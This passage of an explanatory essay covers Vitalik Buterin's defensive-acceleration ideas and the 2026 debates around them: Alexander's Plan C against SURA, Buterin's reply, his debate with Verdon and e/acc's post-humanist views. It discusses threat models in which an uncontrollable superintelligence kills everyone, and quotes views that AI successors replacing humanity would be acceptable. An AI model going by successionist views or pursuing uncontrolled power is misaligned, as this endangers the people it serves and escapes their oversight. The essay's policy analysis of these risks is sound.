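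AI raises the stakes because it could replace soldiers, who can refuse orders. Buterin credits people in the chain of command with preventing nuclear wars, letting the Berlin Wall open and saving lives during the Holocaust. He writes that a dictator with a robot army could get drunk at 10 p.m., get angry at insults on Twitter at 11, and have an invasion under way before midnight. Even an American who completely trusts the current government has reason to want soldiers who can refuse orders from the next one.

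Buterin is not a pacifist. He counts missile shields among defensive technologies, though a country with a good enough shield can attack without fearing retaliation.

### Markets and intention

Buterin does not share the accelerationists' trust in markets, because he thinks "maximize profit" will not by itself lead people to the right technologies. He cites clean air and solar power, as well as an example from his own work. Ethereum runs on several independently written programs, and its community tries to keep any one of them from running more than half of the network. The share of the leading program, Prysm, fell from above 70 percent to under 45 percent without an order from any regulator. Buterin compares the effort to an old libertarian dream in which social pressure replaces antitrust law, but he stresses that the change happened because people worked for it. He notes that many markets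 elsewhere have turned out to be natural monopolies.

An accelerationist could reply that deliberate steering has a terrible record too, and could cite Buterin's own examples. China's one-child policy was highly intentional, and so is the slow drug approval he complains about.

Buterin uses "intention" to mean public debate and culture, which influence what governments, scientists, donors and companies choose to work on, so he would probably answer that he does not have planners in mind. In the 80,000 Hours interview he said that the people who build technology are far from pure profit maximizers. Many of them want to save the world, and especially to be the ones who save it, so a good theory of what to build can change what they do without any new law. Persuasion is gentler than planning, but it can go just as wrong, since public debate also spread the fear of overpopulation.

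This dispute depends more on evidence than the others do. Buterin and an accelerationist can both want cheap solar panels but disagree about what produces them.

### Alexander's case for Plan C

By the autumn of 2026, the safety camp itself was dividing over who may hold power. Scott Alexander, the blogger who had worked on AI 2027, published *Against SURA*, which attacked a strategy he named "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness". He calls people and companies "alignment-pilled" if they are convinced that alignment, or making an AI's goals match human values, is hard and important. *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his definition of SURA, under which alignment-pilled companies must stop building advanced AI even if they expect their rivals to continue. Their alignment-pilled employees should quit, including those who work on safety, and countries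 that understand the danger should ban or heavily restrict AI progress on their own.

Alexander's first choice, Plan A, is a worldwide pause. According to Mowshowitz, he thinks people should try for it but that it probably won't happen, so a large share of the futures in which humanity survives depend on Plan C. In Plan C, companies that take alignment seriously build as large a lead as they can, pause together just before AI becomes really dangerous, and use the lead to make it safe. They release it just before less careful rivals catch up.

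Some work helps one plan but harms the other. Plan A needs an alarmed public, informed politicians and ways to check that nobody is cheating. Plan C needs leading companies that take alignment seriously, and SURA would remove those companies. Alexander argues that SURA makes sense only to someone who holds some combination of these beliefs: that alignment is nearly hopeless, at least under Plan C; that racing is wrong whatever its consequences; that racing uses up precious time; or that resignations help to win a pause. He thinks SURA harms Plan A too.

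Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, supported him with an economic argument. Monitoring an AI closely, or delaying whenever something looks risky, takes money and time that only a company with a lead can spare. If the leaders stopped, the companies behind them would catch up and everyone would take more risks. Decker also thought AI had no realistic path to killing everyone for at least three years, which makes racing for now much easier to defend. The AI company Mechanize sponsored his post, though he promised his views were independent of it.

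### Buterin's reply

*Contra Scott on SURA* (Buterin, 2026), published on 28 November, begins with two forecasts. Some people expect AI to bring a revolution on the scale of industrialization without yet replacing everything humans do. Buterin thinks they will naturally want all of humanity to share it, because people outside Europe learned in the 19th century what it was like to face industrialized opponents without industry of their own. Others expect that within three years there will be superintelligence powerful enough to destroy the world. He thinks they will naturally ask why people who believe this are building it at full speed, and whether those builders belong to "some kind of death cult".

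Buterin objects to a closed race whichever forecast he assumes, though his reasons differ, which makes this essay the clearest case of him treating the dispute as a moral one. His argument from the first forecast can be challenged, however, because a nationalist could look at the 19th century and conclude that his country should industrialize first.

Buterin says that Plan C and open nationalism are "basically the exact same thing". Open nationalism sounds domineering and Plan C sounds wise and careful, but in both, the good guys speed up because AI is dangerous and the bad guys must not get there first. The comparison leaves out the pause, which is the purpose of Plan C and which a country bent on domination has no reason to want. But rivals can see only that a company is racing, not whether it will keep its promise to pause later, so they have the same reason to race as if it had promised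 nothing.

Buterin had considered Alexander one of his heroes since he was a teenager, so he found the argument painful. He accused Alexander of abandoning his own ethics. Alexander's 2010s essay *Guided by the Beauty of our Weapons* had recommended "asymmetric weapons", methods such as logical argument that work better for people who are right than for people who are wrong. Violence doesn't qualify, because it works just as well for bad people. Buterin calls Plan C the exact opposite of those ideals. He suggests that in an average conflict, both sides may have equally good grounds for thinking they are right, and forcing one's own idea of justice on the other side begins to look selfish.

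Buterin blames a change among AI thinkers in the San Francisco Bay Area from a "large-coalition" to a "small-coalition" mentality. Roughly, they used to look for principles that nearly everyone could live by, and now they want the right small group to win. He says he has only medium confidence in all of this.

EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) reports that, as alternatives, he wanted broader defenses and wider access to open-weight AI, meaning models that anyone can download and run. He also wanted to split up the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), presumably so that no single holder could run the model alone. He expected Plan C to breed mistrust even among the safety-minded companies. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) adds cryptographic checks and international oversight to his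 proposals.

### Alexander's answer and the remaining dispute

*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes part of Alexander's reply on X. Alexander said he favored win-win bargaining and therefore preferred a mutual pause that included governments or, failing that, a pause among the companies most convinced that alignment matters. He accepted that the companies might fail to agree, but denied that the better side should surrender when bargaining fails. He hates war, but would not ask Ukraine to give up or good people to desert its army. He would like every country to give up nuclear weapons, but would not ask one to do so while its enemies kept theirs.

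Pace countered with analogies in which the better side's weapon is as deadly as the worse side's. In one, Mexican drug cartels are arming to overthrow the government, and a group of citizens arms to overthrow it first, promising to arrest the cartels and restore democracy afterward. Pace asked whether a government that had stopped the cartels should reward the citizens or arrest them too.

The right analogy depends on how likely the careful company is to succeed. A Ukrainian victory does not threaten to kill the Ukrainians, whereas a superintelligence that nobody can control would kill everyone, whichever company built it. But Pace's comparisons assume that the careful company's AI is about as dangerous as its rival's, and Alexander's case depends on it being safer. Mowshowitz, who objected to much of *Against SURA*, was unsure how hard alignment would be under Plan C. He agreed with Alexander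 that humanity may well end up relying on Plan C, but he expected reasonable versions of SURA to help even that plan. He also put the burden of proof on anyone building something that might kill everyone.

The choice may also be less stark than either man made it seem. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) argued that Alexander had attacked the weakest form of a unilateral pause. In Irving's version, a leading company stops research that makes AI more capable and moves the staff to alignment and products. If its rivals don't follow, it resumes the research. Such a company would give up only some of its lead. Alexander's preferred deal, in which companies promise to pause if others do, is not necessarily easier, because each company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what the others were doing.

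Plan C also needs a lead long enough to allow a pause. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, the pseudonymous CA23 (2026) examined a very similar plan, inferred from the behavior of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. CA23 expected Anthropic to have a lead of less than a month when the time came to pause. Buterin's soft pause would not depend on anyone's lead.

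## How did accelerationists and AI safety advocates respond?

Both camps welcomed the 2023 essay. Rob Wiblin told Buterin in their 80,000 Hours interview that it might be the only thing ever shared approvingly by both Marc Andreessen and AI Notkilleveryoneism Memes, an X account that warns about AI killing everyone. Andreessen's approval was a surprise, given his manifesto's hostility to talk of existential risk.

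Sharing an essay takes little commitment, though, and people could like different parts of this one. A commentator at the cryptocurrency outlet Unchained wrote that week that Buterin was clearly closer to e/acc and seemed to have the least affection for effective altruism. The commentator was glad that Buterin gave "short shrift" to science-fiction fantasies of destructive AI. In fact, Buterin had explained at length how a superintelligence might kill everyone, so the commentator was praising the essay while overlooking its most alarming part. The same commentator called the two camps branches of one Silicon Valley ideology whose flaws lead to authoritarianism, and on that view common ground between them is not a good thing.

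### Did Buterin avoid choosing a side?

Wiblin offered Buterin a cynical explanation, that everyone loved the essay because it had not chosen a side. People who love technology could read that technology is generally good, and people who fear AI could read that AI may be an exception. Governments and companies still had to decide which of these views should guide them now.

Buterin replied that policy has more than one dimension. He thought he could achieve more by influencing what people choose to build than by pushing for faster or slower progress overall. Someone who wants to build things can ask which things to accelerate, and someone in government can ask which incentives to create.

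That is a good answer for an engineer choosing between jobs. It is less useful to a legislator voting on whether to restrict the largest AI models, because that vote does affect how AI develops. Buterin had little to offer the legislator until January 2025, when he proposed liability and the soft pause. But if he mainly wanted to change what people build, his success is better measured by what they built afterward than by who shared the essay.

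### Startups and a conference

Matt Clifford, who had co-led the first AI Safety Summit for the British government in 2023, called defensive acceleration "one of the most important ideas in the world today". He also co-founded Entrepreneur First, which helps people start technology businesses and launched a program for defensive projects inspired by Buterin's essay. Wiblin said founders would receive living expenses for 12 weeks while they looked for partners and ideas. In exchange, Entrepreneur First would get an option to invest $250,000 in each company, and it would spend another 12 weeks preparing the founders to raise money. 80,000 Hours, which grew out of effective altruism and belonged to the camp worried about AI, sent people to this program even though it had "acceleration" in its name. Entrepreneur First extended the deadline for Wiblin's listeners.

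A startup program can carry out only part of Buterin's plan, because the startups it funds have to make money. Secure software and air filters might make money, but a vaccine that its inventors give away probably needs donors such as Balvi. Selecting startups for profit also does not resolve Buterin's doubts about the profit motive.

The d/acc day at Devcon in November 2024 covered biological defense, decentralized AI, brain technology, physical resilience and how the public works out what is true. Buterin gave a ten-minute talk, *The d/acc Vision* (2024). He later called the day the first major d/acc event, though the audience at an Ethereum conference was bound to be friendly.

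In January 2025, Buterin wrote that most of the responses he had seen were positive. He listed progress from the past year, including open-source vaccines, growing interest in indoor air, a breakthrough for prediction markets (where people bet on future events), and zero-knowledge proofs in government identity documents. Some of the listed work, including Community Notes, was older than the essay. The list is good evidence that people want to build such things, but it doesn't show that the essay caused them to.

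### The debate with Verdon

Guillaume Verdon, the founder of e/acc, debated Buterin on the a16z crypto podcast in March 2026. Verdon also runs Extropic, which develops computer chips for AI, so a slowdown could cost him money. Eddy Lazzarin, the chief technology officer of a16z crypto, and Shaw Walters, the founder of Eliza Labs, joined them. Lazzarin was not neutral either, since he argues against an AI pause in another episode released by a16z. The firm re-released the debate in April as *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026).

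The participants spent more than 20 minutes on thermodynamics, entropy and civilization before reaching what the program calls the core disagreement. Verdon's written case, which he made with bayeslord while writing as Beff Jezos, also starts from physics. They claimed that the universe favors things that think, and concluded that people should follow the "will of the universe" toward larger and smarter civilizations. In their view, a civilization does well when it grows, and AI matters because it lets civilization grow much faster.

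Dissipative adaptation is the physicist Jeremy England's term for the supposed tendency of matter to organize itself to use up energy. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, an essay on the physics behind e/acc, describes this tendency as favoring "super-organisms" such as countries and markets as well as living things. The tendency alone doesn't explain intelligence, because wildfires and hurricanes use up a great deal of energy without thinking. The argument also doesn't clearly explain why anyone needs an accelerationist movement. A movement is unnecessary if the universe reliably produces smarter civilizations anyway. But if people's efforts make a difference, people can influence where technology goes, and Buterin can ask them to choose a direction.

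Growth is also a doubtful measure of success. *On the Debate Between Jezos and Leahy* is a post about Verdon's earlier debate with the AI safety campaigner Connor Leahy. One reader of the post remarked that the usual word for something with the strongest tendency to grow is "cancer", which often kills its host.

Buterin and Verdon then spent about 18 minutes on open-source software, open hardware and AI that runs on people's own machines, compared with about 8 on whether to slow AI down. Their written positions on openness are close because both oppose central control of AI, Verdon for the sake of growth and Buterin for fear of lock-in. They would disagree if one giant project could grow civilization faster than thousands of small ones. By Verdon's reasoning, the giant project would then be better, while Buterin would still oppose it.

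They disagreed about slowing AI down. Coinlive, relaying summaries by the news outlet PANews, reported that Buterin named two dangers. One was that powerful AI would spread to people who would use it to cause a catastrophe. The other, which he said kept him awake at night, was permanent authoritarian control, under which AI might predict dissent and crush it before it formed. He thought slowing AI by four years would be worthwhile to reduce these dangers.

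Buterin said he did not oppose artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work about as well as people can. He thought AGI would be safer if it arrived in eight years rather than four, but he considered a 400-year delay unacceptable. Part of his reasoning, according to Coinlive, was that some kinds of progress have to involve people and respect their circumstances, and more computing power can't speed these up. He pointed out that some people build advanced technology in the same city where others are homeless, and called this an "extremely imbalanced acceleration" typical of American society.

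Homelessness is an odd argument for delay, since four more years would reduce it only if people used the time to build houses. The comparison between 4 years and 400 is more useful because it shows that Buterin weighs the harm of delay against the danger, whereas someone who wants to wait until AI is provably safe would set no limit on the delay. An accelerationist could accept his method and dispute the result by arguing that too many people would die during four years without AI's medical benefits.

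Buterin also wondered whether humanity could slow down and take the eight-year path, which brings him closer to Verdon's skepticism about steering. But he still thought people should try.

The cynic Wiblin described could have predicted this argument. In 2023 Buterin had only asked accelerationists to approve of a picture of a fork in the road. Now he was proposing to delay AI development by a specific number of years, and he was arguing against e/acc's founder.

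### Humanity's successors

The claim that the two camps share values assumes that accelerationists want humanity to survive. Most probably do, but the founding notes of e/acc make it doubtful that the movement requires this. Verdon and bayeslord wrote that it has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life", meaning that they did not care whether minds run on brains or machines.

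In *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* (December 2023), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that Verdon supported actions he thought would probably kill everyone, and considered that outcome good. Mowshowitz also reported the view of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who developed much of the argument that superintelligence would cause extinction. Yudkowsky doubted that he and Verdon had anything to debate, because they seemed to agree about which actions lead to which outcomes. They differed because Yudkowsky thought the outcome terrible and Verdon thought it good. If Yudkowsky was right, the best-known members of the two camps shared a forecast but not values, which is the reverse of the popular account.

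Several readers thought this was unfair to Verdon. One complained that Mowshowitz had spent too much time on what Yudkowsky thought Verdon believed. The reader instead quoted passages from the founding notes. In those passages, Verdon and bayeslord say that some in e/acc, including Verdon, consider themselves post-humanists. To reach the stars, they write, "the light of consciousness/intelligence will have to be transduced to non-biological substrates". They compare attachment to the human form with the old belief that the Earth is the center of the universe. They also argue that humans would never have existed if all our ancestor species had feared their evolutionary offshoots.

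The quotations show that Verdon cared about consciousness, which some of his critics had denied, but not that he valued human survival for its own sake. In these passages, humans matter because they are conscious and intelligent, and anything else with those qualities could take their place. That view is compatible with wanting everyone alive today to live on in a machine, but also with losing them all, provided that their successors have rich enough minds.

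Another reader passed on a friend's defense of e/acc. The friend said Verdon did not expect AI to kill everyone and thought a world with less consciousness would be worth less. The friend called e/acc a philosophy of "alignment by default". Killing all of humanity would be an enormous economic loss, so people who trust markets expect them to prevent it. On this account, the dispute is about a forecast. The forecast is not reassuring, because markets discipline companies through customers and competitors, and a machine that could do without people would not need customers.

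Verdon and bayeslord told readers not to worry about "zombie" AIs, which are intelligent but feel nothing, because evolution and thermodynamics would put such machines at a disadvantage. One of Mowshowitz's readers asked for evidence for or against this claim. Another found it plausible that consciousness is useful, since evolution produced it, but doubted that fun or happiness gives a mind much of an advantage. A third thought that the first AGI would probably not be conscious. If so, even someone who cares only about consciousness, not biology, has a reason to slow down.

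One way to distinguish the two kinds of disagreement is to ask what a person would do if the hopeful forecast turned out to be wrong. One reader, who largely believed that almost any AI would care about other conscious minds, endorsed a statement that included backing off if somebody convinced him this was false. He and Yudkowsky want much the same thing but disagree about what AI will do. Someone with no allegiance to biological life has less reason to back off.

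Verdon does not speak for everyone in the movement he founded. Mowshowitz cited surveys in which perhaps 15 percent of people with "e/acc" in their Twitter profiles endorsed the view he attributed to Verdon. He believed most of the others wanted people to survive but had not thought the scenarios through. Surveys of people who put slogans in their profiles are rough evidence at best, but these suggest that the shared-values reading fits the typical accelerationist much better than it fits Verdon.

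Some safety advocates don't value the human body for its own sake either. The friend who defended e/acc pointed out that many effective altruists are utilitarians, who judge actions by the total well-being they produce, and that a consistent utilitarian can't treat humans as special. Many people in AI safety circles would also be happy to upload their minds to computers.

The philosopher Émile Torres, who criticizes both camps, built a broader charge on this overlap. Journalists had begun to use the label "AI successionism" for the belief that AI is humanity's rightful heir and should take over even if humans go extinct. In *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, Torres (2026) argued that the label makes a common view look like a fringe one. According to Torres, most people who hold the dominant Silicon Valley worldview want posthumans to replace the human species, and many of them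 reject AI successionism only because they want the posthumans to be transformed versions of themselves.

Buterin fits that description uncomfortably well, since his answer to superintelligence ends with people merging with AI and uploading their minds. But Torres's category is so broad that it includes both people who want the option of leaving their bodies and people who don't mind whether anyone alive today survives. People alive today become the posthumans under Buterin's plan but may die under the successionists' plan.

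### One try, and too little time

Safety advocates were more willing to trust Buterin than to adopt his strategy. In December 2023, before Verdon and Leahy had announced a moderator for their planned debate, Mowshowitz suggested Buterin. Nielsen called the essay thoughtful and urged anyone interested in technology's effect on humanity to read it carefully. Neither compliment was an endorsement of d/acc as a way to survive superintelligence. Two objections explain why someone could admire Buterin's values and still doubt his plan.

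One objection is that his examples, London's smog and the damage to the ozone layer, were problems that people lived through and then fixed. Many who fear superintelligence think humanity may get only one try at building it safely, because after a bad enough mistake nobody would be left to correct it. Chemists warned in 1974 that common industrial gases would destroy ozone, but governments did not sign the Montreal Protocol until 1987, two years after scientists had reported a hole over Antarctica. That was quick for a treaty, but it would have been far too slow if the first hole had been fatal.

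The objection weakens Buterin's examples more than d/acc itself, which is an attempt to prepare defenses before an attack. Defenders can also practice on weaker threats. They can test air filters against ordinary flu, and ordinary criminals test computer security every day. But a filter that stops flu might not stop a disease that a superintelligence designed to get past it, and defenders might get only one chance to stop that disease.

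The other objection is that the defenses may not be ready in time. Buterin called this "a fair critique" when he spoke to Wiblin in 2024, and it later led him to propose the soft pause. He told Wiblin that his own timelines were very wide, with some probability on 5 years, some on 50 and some on 500, so it made sense for people to do some work for each. He added that even if only five years remain, people who want to delay AI can learn from the long-term work what the extra time would be for.

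How good that answer is depends on how soon one expects superintelligence. Suppose a defense takes 15 years to build and is useful only if it is ready before superintelligence arrives. Someone who sees a 70 percent chance that superintelligence will take longer than 15 years should expect 70 percent of the defense's value. Someone who sees a 10 percent chance should expect 10 percent of it and should probably work on something faster, even if the two agree completely on how good it would be to have the defense. Knowing how to use extra time also helps only if someone acts to delay superintelligence.

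By the 2026 debate, Buterin was comparing AGI in four years with AGI in eight. A 15-year project might not finish by either date, unless superintelligence took much longer to follow or AI sped up the work, as he had argued in his reply to AI 2027. Some of his defenses need far less time, since shops already sell air filters and programmers can fix insecure software now. The brain-computer interfaces he hopes for are much further off, and without them he expects humans to end up as pets even in a peaceful future.
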